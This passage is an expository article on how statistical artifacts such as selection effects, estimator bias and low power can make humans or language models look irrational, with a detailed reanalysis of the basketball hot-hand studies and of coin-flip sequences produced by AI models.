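# When alleged reasoning failures of AI systems are artifacts of the analyst's statistics

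## What a claim that a reasoner is irrational rests on

Psychologists test people for faults of reasoning, and AI researchers test language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text) for many of the same faults. When they report that a reasoner is biased, contradicts itself or cannot follow an argument, their evidence is usually a statistic, which can suggest a fault that the reasoner does not have. Such a result is an *artifact*, produced by the method of measurement or analysis rather than by the thing measured. Artifacts have misled psychologists about the "hot hand", for example, the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again.

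A group can appear too optimistic on a common psychological measure even if nobody in it holds a false belief. Psychologists have often asked people to compare their own risk of some misfortune with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks must average out to the average risk, so a group mean below zero is usually taken to show that people are too optimistic. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to imaginary respondents who know their own future exactly. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Those 6% answer +3, and the other 94% cautiously answer −1, though they know they will escape the disease. The group mean is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which would usually be read as optimism. The mean is negative because the scale stops at +3, and the 6% would have to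 answer nearly +16 to bring it to zero.

### The four steps of a claim

A claim that a reasoner is irrational rests on four steps. The analyst selects cases, computes a statistic from them, decides what value the statistic would have for a reasoner without the fault, and draws a conclusion from the difference between the two values. In the lung cancer example, the analyst made the mistake in the third step, by assuming that the value for a reasoner without the fault would be 0 when it would be −0.76.

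A claim that a reasoner is irrational rests partly on which cases were counted. If the rule for choosing cases is related to the outcome, it can distort the result, which is called a *selection effect*. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI models to repair. The audit covered 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that reject working solutions. It would be wrong to apply that figure to the whole set, because flawed tests make models fail, so problems with flawed tests were more likely to be audited. For the whole set, the audit supports a minimum of about 16% (59.4% of 27.6%).

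**The statistic computed.** An *estimator* is the rule that turns data into an estimate, such as taking the share of right answers (8 right out of 10 gives 80%). Before choosing a rule, the analyst has to choose what to estimate, and that choice can determine the conclusion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the chance that an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) succeeds at least once in several attempts from the chance that it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and a 42% chance of three successes in a row. Two analysts who both counted correctly could therefore disagree about whether the agent is nearly infallible or unreliable, because they estimated different things.

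The *null expectation* is the average value that a statistic would take for a reasoner without the alleged fault, under the same procedure. It was −0.76 for the respondents who knew their future. Sometimes an analyst can calculate it on paper, as in that case, and sometimes a simulation is easier. A *permutation test* computes the statistic for every reordering of the observed data and uses the results for comparison. Suppose an analyst suspects that a model's accuracy falls during a session, and the model gets the first three of six questions right and the last three wrong. Those answers can be arranged in 20 different orders, and only one puts all the right answers first. If order made no difference, that pattern would turn up 5% of the time.

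A claim that a reasoner is irrational presupposes a *normative standard*, which is the answer, or pattern of answers, that the analyst treats as rational or correct. Suppose that 5 in 100 emails are fraudulent, and that a certain phrase is four times as likely to appear in a fraudulent email as in an honest one. An email with the phrase has only about a 17% chance of being fraudulent, so a model should call it honest to get the most answers right. An analyst whose standard is "follow the clue" will count that answer as a fault. But if missing a fraud is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should flag the email. Hahn and Harris (2014), in a review of research on human bias, point out that leaning toward one answer is rational whenever one possibility is more common than the other or one error is worse than the other. They add that experimenters rarely assess either condition.

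The usual standard for stated confidence is *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right.

An analyst who finds a gap between the observed and the expected value still has to justify the conclusion drawn from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats this as a general problem with benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI models. It writes the logic as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Even inferring how a model would do on further questions of the same kind requires assumptions, for example that the model did not train on the test questions and that the test has enough questions. Inferring a limit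 of ability from a low score requires more, because the analyst has to rule out other explanations of the score.

One of those explanations is the way the analyst set up the test. A model's *capability* is what it can do under some suitable prompt, and its *behavior* is what it does under the prompt used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ask whether an evaluator has measured something intrinsic to the model or "an artifact of your prompt". The surrounding software matters just as much. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Its developers first reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model. Their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the same model scored 78% when it ran inside Anthropic's own coding tool. The first score accurately recorded the model's behavior in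 the original setup but understated its capability. The developers do not know what caused the jump, and the older Opus 4.1 did better in the original setup.

Hahn and Harris would call an error a bias of the reasoner only if it met three conditions. It must hold on average and not just in some instances, appear across a broad range of situations, and leave the reasoner worse off, starting with a loss of accuracy. They think most psychological research on bias fails to show at least one of the three.

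A critic who attributes a result to an artifact also needs evidence. The lung cancer arithmetic proves that people without the fault could produce a negative mean, but not that real people lack the fault. To find out whether they do, Harris and colleagues turned to rare *pleasant* events, for which optimism and the artifact predict opposite results. Real optimists should rate their own chances of these events above average, while the artifact pushes the mean below zero for any rare event, pleasant or not. Some earlier studies had found the artifact's pattern, but the theory that people think of their own chances and neglect everyone else's also predicts it. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the artifacts and found no remaining optimism.

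### Picking cases by a noisy score

A common selection effect can make one of two equally able models look worse. Two models, A and B, answer 1,000 questions. Each has an 80% chance of getting any question right, and their errors are independent. Model A misses 200. An analyst compares the models on only those 200, perhaps believing they are the hard ones. A scores 0%, because the analyst chose the questions it missed, and B scores about 80%. A seems to lack a skill that B has, but A would also score about 80% if it answered the same 200 questions again.

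This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme noisy score to score less extremely when measured again. A did not improve between the two runs. Its first score reflected both ability and luck, and the analyst kept only the questions on which A was unlucky.

With real questions, which differ in difficulty, the score usually returns only part of the way to the average. Suppose each model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of the 1,000 questions and a 65% chance on the other half. The average is still 80% and A still misses about 200 questions, but about 175 of those come from the harder half, and A scores about 69% on the 200 in a second run. If A missed exactly the same 200 on every run, its second score would be 0% again, and the analyst would have found a real weakness. A second run is therefore an easy check, but the analyst needs to run it on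 the model whose errors were used to select the questions.

*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) gives the general rule. If scores on two measures are expressed as distances from the mean in standard deviations, the expected score on one measure is *r* times the score on the other, where *r* is the correlation between them. In the 1,000-question example the errors are independent, so *r* is zero and the scores return all the way to 80%. Shanks criticizes research on unconscious perception in which experimenters select participants who seem unaware of a stimulus and then show that it affected them anyway. In a simulation of 200 participants with a correlation of 0.28, those who scored zero or below on awareness still averaged 64 on the performance measure, compared with 101 for the whole group. Shanks argues that the procedure must produce such results for purely statistical reasons, so they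 cannot by themselves establish unconscious perception.

### Random error and bias

Random error is the part of a result that would change if someone repeated the measurement. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of random error in tests of language models. A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and the questions are only a sample of those the test's designers could have asked. If a model would be right on half of all the true-or-false questions they could have asked, its score on a sample of 100 will typically differ from 50 by about 5 points. Another model's score of 52 is therefore no evidence that it is better, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question.

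The typical size of this error falls with the square root of the number of questions, reaching half a percentage point at 10,000 questions. Running the models again on the same 100 questions helps less, because it averages out the variation between runs but not the variation due to which questions were drawn. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question removes much of that second variation. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of models near 50% accuracy needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging over many runs can reduce that to between 2 and 4 points.

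In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimator's average value over many samples and the true value. Collecting more data in the same way may not remove it. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with the official count. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents who were not a random sample, overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 37% on average. A designed survey of 2,700 people was off by 14%. Recruiting another 25,000 respondents in the same way would have narrowed the larger survey's margin of error without correcting the overstatement.

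*Finite-sample bias* is the bias that exists when data are limited, and it does go away with more data. Consider an estimator that adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer before it takes the share. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, it averages 75% on tests of 10 questions, a finite-sample bias of 5 points. With 1,000 questions the bias is less than a tenth of a point. Hahn and Harris discuss this estimator because it is often closer to the truth than the plain share. Its average squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is lower for most true values. In the example, its typical error on 10 questions is 11.7 points, against 12.6 for the plain share. But someone who compares the 75% with 80% and reports that the model falls short is mistaking the estimator's bias for a failure of the model.

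The word "bias" can mean a fault of the reasoner, such as a model's habit of preferring the first option in a list whatever the options are, or a property of the analyst's rule. Hahn and Harris found that psychologists use the term for "almost polar opposites". The two meanings are even easier to confuse in AI research, where the reasoner is itself a statistical model. "Estimator bias" and "finite-sample bias" are properties of the analyst's rule and would remain even if a faultless model took the test. Switching to a better rule would not correct a "biased model", because the fault is in the model itself.

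### Why a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A nonsignificant result is strong evidence against an effect of a given size only if the test has high *statistical power*, the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. If one model's true accuracy is 5 percentage points higher than another's, both are near 50%, and each answers a separate set of 164 questions, the power is only about 15%, so about 85% of such tests would find no significant difference.

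*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a sample size calculation had called for 1,800. The trial's power was only 5%, no higher than the test's false positive rate. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. The paper also describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only 5 had reached significance, but all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

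The same thing happened in the research on unconscious learning that Shanks reviews. In 67 experiments, tests of whether participants were aware of a hidden pattern were non-significant, and the experimenters concluded that the participants were unaware of it. The pooled results showed a small but significant degree of awareness. The average power of the tests was about 0.2.

A non-significant test for a fault does not show that the fault is absent, even if an earlier analysis of the same data gave a significant result. The range of effects that the data still allow is more informative. A narrow range close to zero is good reason to think that any fault is small, but a wide range leaves the question open.

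### Artifacts that hide a failure

A statistical artifact can hide a real failure as well as create a false one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that always returns an empty response passes those tasks and so scores 38% on the airline section, while an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 35%. The null expectation for an agent with no skill is therefore 38%, and anyone who reads that score as partial mastery of the airline's rules has missed a complete failure. The paper also found that weak checks in KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs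 by 31 percentage points.

Graders that are too strict cause errors in the other direction. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Anthropic advises developers that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. CORE-Bench's developers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted eight that the automatic grader had failed, and dropped a ninth task that nobody could reproduce any longer. The score rose from 78% to 95%. These errors had gone largely unnoticed when the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to solve a task in a way the grader did not expect.

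The CORE-Bench developers recommend checking by hand the last tasks that agents still fail. This is a good way to find graders that are too strict, but checking failures alone can only raise a score. Finding wrong answers that a grader accepted also requires checking a sample of the passes.

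## Streaks in basketball shooting: a proof and a reanalysis

Basketball players, coaches and fans widely believe in the hot hand. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this belief and called it "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". For three decades, psychologists and economists treated their result as a leading example of human irrationality. Two economists then proved that the study's main statistic was biased, and when they corrected the bias, the same data supported the belief in the hot hand.

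### The 1985 study

Gilovich and colleagues suspected that people see streaks where there is only chance. They asked 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61% of his shots after a hit and 42% after a miss.

The researchers then looked for such a difference in real shooting. In the game records of nine Philadelphia 76ers, players did slightly worse after consecutive hits, but games are a poor test because defenders may guard a player more closely after he scores a few times. The central evidence therefore came from an experiment without defenders. Twenty-six players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams each took about 100 shots from a distance at which the experimenters expected them to make about half. The players changed position after every shot.

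For each player, the researchers compared the shooting percentage after three or more straight hits with the percentage after three or more straight misses. The averages were 49% and 45%. One woman never made three shots in a row, and among the 25 players with both percentages, the average difference was 3 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time, so the researchers concluded that the players' shots resembled coin tosses.

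They had assumed that a consistent shooter, whose chance of a hit never changes, would have an average difference of zero. Even if that were true, their data could not rule out a hot hand. The difference had a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of nearly 5 points, so the data were compatible with anything from about −6 to +12 points.

### Why the share after a hit is too low

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy* that the assumption itself was also wrong. In their simplest example, someone flips a fair coin three times, writes down the result of each flip that comes right after a head, and calculates what share of those results are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences.

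| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | none |
| TTH | 0 | – | none |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Six of the sequences have a share, and those shares average (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Yet the coin is no less likely to land heads after a head. Of the eight flips in the table that follow a head, four are heads.

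The average share is lower because every sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. HHH contains two heads that follow heads, but it has the same weight in the average as THH, which contains one. Heads that follow heads tend to occur together in the same sequence, so each counts for less.

The proof extends this reasoning to longer sequences. If we choose one of a sequence's written-down flips at random, the chance that it is a head equals the expected share of heads. When a flip that follows a head is itself a head, the person writes down the next flip too, so there are more flips to choose from and this one is less likely to be chosen than if it had been a tail. The random choice therefore favors tails, except at the last flip, which has no flip after it.

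The theorem holds for any constant chance of success *p* between 0 and 1, any sequence of *n* ≥ 3 trials, and any streak length from 1 to *n* − 2. The expected share of successes on trials that follow a streak of successes is below *p*, counting only sequences that contain such a trial. This is a finite-sample bias, which disappears as the sequence grows. It is also a selection effect, because earlier outcomes determine which trials count. The same arithmetic applies to any record with two possible outcomes, including coin flips written by a language model.

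For streaks of one, there is an exact formula. If a sequence of *n* trials contains *h* successes, the expected share of successes after a success is (*h* − 1)/(*n* − 1). One success has been used up as the preceding trial, which leaves *h* − 1 successes among the other *n* − 1 trials. In the table, the three sequences with two heads have shares of 1/2, 0 and 1, and their average is indeed (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Averaging over the possible numbers of successes gives:

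E = [p − (1 − (1 − p)^n)/n] × [n/(n − 1)] / [1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)]

The last division adjusts for sequences with no success before the final trial, which have no share. For three flips of a fair coin, the first bracket is 1/2 − (7/8)/3 = 5/24. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 5/16, and dividing by 3/4 gives 5/12, the value in the table.

With 100 flips, the formula gives 49.5%, so the bias for streaks of one is only half a percentage point. The bias grows quickly with the length of the streak. A consistent 50% shooter who takes 100 shots can expect to make about 46% of the shots that follow three hits and 35% of those that follow five.

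Part of the increase comes from a longer streak using up more hits. If a player makes 50 of 100 shots and three of the hits form the streak, 47 hits remain among the other 97 shots, or about 48.5%. The rest comes from the way streaks overlap. After three hits in a row, a fourth hit makes the next shot count as well, but after a miss no shot counts until the player has made three more in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo found no simple formula for streaks longer than one hit, so they calculated the bias by computer.

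### Correcting the estimate

For the same reason, the percentage after three misses is too high. Subtracting it from the percentage after three hits roughly doubles the bias. For a 50% shooter who takes 100 shots and has no hot hand, the difference averages about −8 percentage points. A player who shoots equally well after three hits and after three misses therefore shows some sign of a hot hand.

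Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the null expectation separately for each of the 25 players, using the player's shooting percentage and number of shots. The correction raised the average difference from +3 to +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7, so the data are compatible with about 4 to 22 points. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) was 12 points above the median one in the 2015–16 season. Some individual corrections were larger than 8 points. For one player, who took only 50 shots, the difference rose from 7 points to 24.

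Before the correction, 15 of the 25 players had shot better after three hits than after three misses. After it, 19 leaned toward streakiness. If each player were equally likely to lean either way, 19 or more would lean toward streakiness less than 1% of the time.

A permutation test gives a similar result without a formula for the bias. For a player who made 50 of 100 shots, the analyst shuffles the order of the hits and misses and recalculates the difference between the shooting percentages after three hits and after three misses. There are about 10^29 possible orders, too many to go through, so the analyst uses a large random sample.

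The shuffled records show what a consistent shooter with 50 hits would produce. Their differences average about −8 points rather than zero because the same biased calculation is used for them and the real record. To test a whole team, the analyst shuffles each player's shots separately and compares the team averages. In Miller and Sanjurjo's permutation test of all the players, chance alone would produce an average difference as large as the real one less than 1% of the time.

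The statisticians David Ritzwoller and Joseph Romano recommend permutation tests for this problem. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2021), they prove that no other kind of test has exactly the false positive rate the analyst chooses. They also simulated a standard test that ignores the bias. It should have wrongly flagged 5% of consistent shooters as streaky, but for streaks of three in 100 shots it flagged only 2%. A test that strict also misses more players who really are streaky.

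### How large is a hot hand of 13 points?

Miller and Sanjurjo regard 13 points as a conservative estimate, because three hits in a row are an unreliable sign that a player is hot. Suppose a player normally makes 45% of her shots, but is hot 15% of the time and then makes 65%. If she has just made three in a row, the chance that she is hot is only about 35%, since many such streaks are luck. If her state does not change before the next shot, she has about a 52% chance of making it. After three misses, her chance is about 46%. A hot hand worth 20 points would therefore show up as a difference of only about 6 points, even with unlimited data.

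Whether the estimate is conservative depends on how the hot hand works. Miller and Sanjurjo simulated players who switch between normal and hot periods, and the estimator understated the hot hand by more than their correction allows for. They also simulated players whose hits directly raise their chance on the next shot and whose misses lower it. For those players the bias was smaller than for a consistent shooter, so the correction would be somewhat too large. Miller and Sanjurjo think real shooting probably combines the two, which would still make 13 points an underestimate. We cannot settle this with the theorem, because it covers only shooters whose chance of success does not depend on earlier shots.

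A permutation test cannot settle it either. It can show that the order of a player's hits and misses is unlikely to be random, but a player who starts badly and slowly warms up would also produce an unusual order. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, studied all the free throws from five NBA seasons and found patterns that fit a hot hand. They suspected that the patterns arose because players have better and worse periods, not because a hit makes the next one more likely, but they said free throws could not show which explanation was right.

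### The same correction in other experiments

The bias also affected studies that had seemed to confirm the 1985 result. Avugos and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each. The players made about 52% of their shots after three hits and 54% after three misses, a difference of −2 points. But the expected difference for a shooter with a constant 50% chance of making each of 40 shots is −20 points, so the corrected difference is about +18 points.

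That figure is less reliable than it looks. Miller and Sanjurjo could not obtain the raw data, so they worked from the published averages and could not run a permutation test. The correction is also ten times the observed difference, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that the players were 50% shooters.

The NBA's annual three-point contest provides better evidence. Koehler and Conley (2003) had found no hot hand in four years of contests. Miller and Sanjurjo collected 28 years and studied the 33 players who had taken at least 100 shots. The average corrected difference was +8 percentage points, and 8 of the 33 were significantly streaky when tested individually.

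They also analyzed an experiment by Jagacinski, Newell and Isaac (1979), which researchers on the hot hand had overlooked, and one of their own.

| Experiment | Shots per player | Corrected difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Avugos and colleagues | 40 | +18 |
| Gilovich and colleagues | about 100 | +13 |
| Three-point contest | at least 100 | +8 |
| Jagacinski and colleagues | 540 | +7 |
| Miller and Sanjurjo | more than 900 | +4 |

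All five differences are positive, and they get smaller as the number of shots per player rises. The players and settings differed, so this may be a coincidence, but the experiments with the most shots per player suggest a smaller hot hand than the 1985 data do.

### Does pooling the shots remove the effect?

Miller and Sanjurjo first circulated their proof in 2015, and some newspapers misreported it. *The New York Times* wrote that in a series of four coin flips, only 40.5% of heads are followed by another head. In *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips*, the computer scientist Dan Gusfield (2018) objected that this is false because the 16 possible sequences contain 24 heads in the first three positions, and 12 of those, or 50%, are followed by another head. The 40.5% figure comes from calculating a percentage for each sequence and then averaging the percentages, which doesn't count every flip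 equally.

Gusfield concludes that the 1985 researchers made no mathematical error and that the two sides only disagree about whether to analyze flips or whole sequences. Gusfield is right about the coin but too generous to the 1985 study. The researchers calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged across players, and that procedure needs a lower null expectation. Gusfield accepts that an analyst with one short record of a 50% shooter should compare it with a number below 50%.

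Pooling the shots does not support the 1985 conclusion either. With every shot in the Cornell experiment weighted equally, the players made 57% of the 313 shots that followed three hits and 40% of the 400 that followed three misses, so the difference rises to 17 points. Averaging by player had hidden much of this difference because it gave equal weight to a man who missed all three of his shots after three hits and a man who made 25 of his 30 such shots.

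Pooling, however, can make differences in skill between players look like a hot hand, because better shooters have more streaks of hits and worse shooters have more streaks of misses. The woman who never made three in a row hit 25% of her shots. She contributed 37 shots to the group that followed three misses and none to the group that followed three hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo adjusted for each player's skill and for the bias that this adjustment brings back, the difference between the two groups was 13.9 points, with a standard error of 5.8, which is close to the 13 points from the first method.

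### How much depends on one player

Five of the 25 players were significantly streaky in Miller and Sanjurjo's reanalysis. If no player were streaky, 25 tests with a 5% false positive rate would produce about one such result on average, and there would be a 72% chance of at least one. Five is therefore good evidence that somebody in the group was streaky, but it does not show which players were, because some of the five could be false positives.

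Ritzwoller and Romano therefore used a stricter standard, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole group at 5%. Only one player, labelled shooter 109 in the data file, met it consistently. He missed his first nine shots. Soon afterwards he made 16 out of 17, missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Gilovich and colleagues noticed him in 1985, but replied that "we might expect one significant result out of 26 by chance". His result was much stronger than one that just reached significance, which chance could reasonably explain. In Ritzwoller and Romano's simplest test, only about 1 in 10,000 shuffles of his shots looked as streaky as the real order. The chance of even one such result among 26 consistent shooters is about 0.3%.

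They then removed Shooter 109 and repeated the tests on the rest. Most of the evidence for streakiness was no longer significant, but the comparison Miller and Sanjurjo had emphasized, between shots after three hits and shots after three misses, remained significant. On their figures, the average corrected difference without him is still about 11 points. Ritzwoller and Romano state in their abstract that the evidence against randomness is limited to this shooter, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Removing the streakiest player after seeing the data also lowers the average of those who remain, even in a group of consistent shooters, so the repeated tests were somewhat too strict.

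The strength of the evidence also depends on the streak length. When Ritzwoller and Romano compared shots after hits with shots after misses for all the players together, chance would produce the result for streaks of three only 0.4% of the time. The figure was 4% for streaks of two, 7% for streaks of four, and 15% for single hits and misses. Miller and Sanjurjo had reason to focus on streaks of three, because earlier studies had done so and psychologists have found that people tend to see a streak as beginning with the third event. They also reported results for streaks of two and four, with corrected differences of 5.4 and 10 points. Still, a reader who saw only the result for three would think the evidence stronger than it is.

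Ritzwoller and Romano's most serious criticism concerns statistical power. They used the differences between NBA players to estimate how large a realistic hot hand might be. In their example, half of all players are streaky. A streaky player's chance of a hit rises by 3.8 percentage points after three hits and falls by the same amount after three misses. Each shift is half the gap between a player at the 75th percentile of NBA shooting and one at the 25th. By their formula, the 1985 experiment had only about 25% power to detect this effect. Reaching 80% power would take about 17,000 shots, and the experiment had 2,515. None of the four controlled experiments they examined had adequate power for streaks of three.

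Low power undermines the original conclusion that there is no hot hand, and it also makes the corrected estimate less trustworthy. In Ritzwoller and Romano's example, the true average difference across all players would be 3.8 points. With a standard error of 4.7, an estimate needs to reach about 7.7 points to be significant, even in a one-sided test, so any significant estimate would be at least twice the true value.

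The example assumes that a player's chance of making a shot varies less from moment to moment than shooting percentages vary between NBA players. Someone who thinks hot players improve dramatically for short periods would reject that assumption and expect an experiment of this size to be more informative. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the data cannot show whether the average hot hand is small or large.

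### The hot hand in games

In games, players often shoot worse after a streak of hits. *Hand down, Man down* examined 26 NBA players, who made 43.9% of their shots during hot streaks of at least three hits and 49.2% during cold streaks. If each player has a long record, the estimator's bias is too small to explain this gap. For a 50% shooter with 1,000 shots, the bias is less than one percentage point.

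Defenders and shot selection are more likely explanations. A player who feels hot may try harder shots, and the other team may guard him more closely. Miller and Sanjurjo cite two studies in which the drop after consecutive hits disappeared once the researchers partly adjusted for the defense and shot location.

Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, also studied shots from games. They found that some players have a hot hand, to varying degrees, but that the average player does worse than expected after consecutive hits. Both findings can be true, because a minority of players can be streaky even if the average player is not. Results from the three-point contest may also have limited application to games. Lantis and Nesson (2024) reanalyzed the contest and found a hot hand only across shots from the same location, and players in a game rarely shoot repeatedly from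 one place.

The later research therefore supports a hot hand in some players and some settings. It gives much less support to a general rule that a player who has just scored is a better choice for the next shot. A coach who follows that rule also has to consider how the defense will respond.

### Do people believe in too strong a hot hand?

Miller and Sanjurjo concluded that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion. Their reanalysis is a good answer to the 1985 study if the illusion is the belief that hot hands exist at all. But people can be right that hot hands exist and still exaggerate how strong they are. The economist Daniel Benjamin wrote in 2019 that Miller and Sanjurjo's work had reopened, but not answered, the question of whether people have "a belief in a stronger hot hand than there really is".

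Molyneux (2017) made a similar point about ordinary fans. In Molyneux's experience, fans believe that nearly all athletes sometimes get very hot and that anyone watching can see it, so finding a few streaky shooters would not prove them right.

The fans in the 1985 survey do seem to have expected too large an effect. They predicted a difference of 19 points between shots after a single hit and shots after a single miss. (Ritzwoller and Romano put the expected difference at about 10 points, but that is roughly the gap between the 61% the fans predicted after a hit and the imaginary player's average of 50%.) In the Cornell experiment, the corrected difference after two hits or two misses was 5.4 points, with a standard error of 3, so even the top of the plausible range was about 11. The difference after a single shot should be smaller still, because one shot is weaker evidence of whether a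 player is hot.

This comparison is suggestive at best. As Ritzwoller and Romano note, people often answer questions about imaginary events differently from questions about real ones, and the wording may have encouraged the fans to expect streaks. The fans may also have been thinking of games, or of players unlike those at Cornell.

Some evidence suggests that people can recognize a hot hand as it happens. In the 1985 experiment, the shooter and an observer each placed a small bet before every shot. Gilovich and colleagues tested the bettors one at a time and concluded that they could not predict the results, but these separate tests had little statistical power. Miller and Sanjurjo combined the bets and found that players' hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit than when the bettor had predicted a miss. In another experiment, semi-professional players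 ranked their teammates by how much they thought each one improved after three hits. The rankings had a correlation of 0.6 with the teammates' actual improvement in shooting sessions that the rankers had not watched.

These results count against Molyneux's suggestion that nobody can tell who is hot, but they do not show how hot people think a player is. Someone who bets on a hit may think the chance is 55% or 90%. Ritzwoller and Romano propose asking an observer to state the probability of a hit before each shot, with payments that reward high probabilities when the shot goes in and low ones when it misses. With enough shots, researchers could compare the hot hand people expect with the one players have.

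## Coin-flip sequences written or predicted by language models

AI researchers have asked language models either to write a random sequence of coin flips or to predict the next flip after a streak. Some researchers report that models share the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Researchers who analyze written sequences can repeat the basketball error by choosing the wrong statistic, while those who analyze predictions are more likely to be wrong about what the model should have answered.

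### Two ways to measure alternation

Suppose an analyst asks a model for many sequences of eight fair coin flips. The simplest check is to count how often neighboring flips differ. Eight flips contain seven neighboring pairs, and each pair of fair flips has a 50% chance of differing, so fair sequences average 3.5 alternations. The share of alternations is unbiased because the number of pairs does not depend on how the coin lands. For example, in the eight possible sequences of three flips, 8 of the 16 neighboring pairs differ.

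The analyst could instead calculate the share of heads among the flips that follow a head in each sequence, and then average those shares. The number of flips that follow a head does depend on how the coin lands, so Miller and Sanjurjo's theorem applies. For a fair coin, the average is about 43.3% with sequences of 8 flips, 47.4% with 20 and 49.0% with 50. An analyst who expected 50% would wrongly conclude that a perfect random number generator commits the gambler's fallacy, and collecting more sequences would make that conclusion look more certain.

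The result would also look plausible, because a fair coin would seem to have nearly the same bias as people who try to write random sequences. If heads follows heads 43.3% of the time, tails follows heads 56.7% of the time, and *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) reports that people alternate about 60% of the time. The same statistic could hide a real fault, because a model that repeats itself slightly too often could average 50% and appear random.

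### What models write

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked OpenAI's models to simulate a weighted coin. They tried 13 probabilities of tails, from 5% to 95%, and collected 200 sequences of 50 flips from each model at each probability. They measured the share of tails in each sequence, the longest run, and the chance of each outcome after every combination of three flips. For comparison, they simulated a random coin with the same overall share of tails as the model's sequences.

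The researchers' main model, a version of GPT-3.5, roughly matched the requested probabilities, but its sequences stayed too close to the average and their longest runs were too short. GPT-4's sequences varied even less. When the requested probability was exactly 50%, the models mostly wrote heads and tails in strict alternation, so the researchers presented their results for 51% instead, which makes the models look more random than they were with a fair coin. Models did not always avoid long runs, however. When asked for a coin that favors tails, two versions of ChatGPT mostly ended up repeating "tails".

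Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave the prompts "Flip 20 coins" and "Flip 20 fair coins" to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. For most of the analysis, they cut each sequence into overlapping windows of eight flips, to match earlier studies of people. (They put the number of windows at 19, but 20 flips contain only 13.) Most models switched between heads and tails an average of around 5 times per window, compared with 3.5 for a fair coin, even at settings that make their output more random. More than 94% of the sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of those that people write.

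Neither study relies on the biased statistic. Van Koevering and Kleinberg counted alternations, runs and short patterns, and tested how well a statistical model could predict the eighth flip in a window from the previous seven. Bigelow and colleagues did calculate chances after particular flips, but they did the same calculation for the simulated coin, so any bias would affect both sides of the comparison. The later studies discussed below do not use the biased statistic either. These studies therefore provide no example of AI researchers making the basketball error, although they are too few to represent the whole field. The error remains a risk, especially with short windows. Cutting 20 flips into windows of eight leaves the expected share of alternations at 50%, but it would lower the expected share of heads after heads from 47.4% to 43.3%.

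### Other explanations for the alternation

Even an unbiased statistic must be compared with the right null expectation. A model that wrote four heads and four tails in random order would average 4 alternations in eight flips, because an even split leaves more opportunities to alternate than an uneven one. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that models do balance heads and tails too evenly, which could explain part of the excess alternation. This balance cannot explain an average of 5, because no mix of heads and tails in random order averages more than 4.

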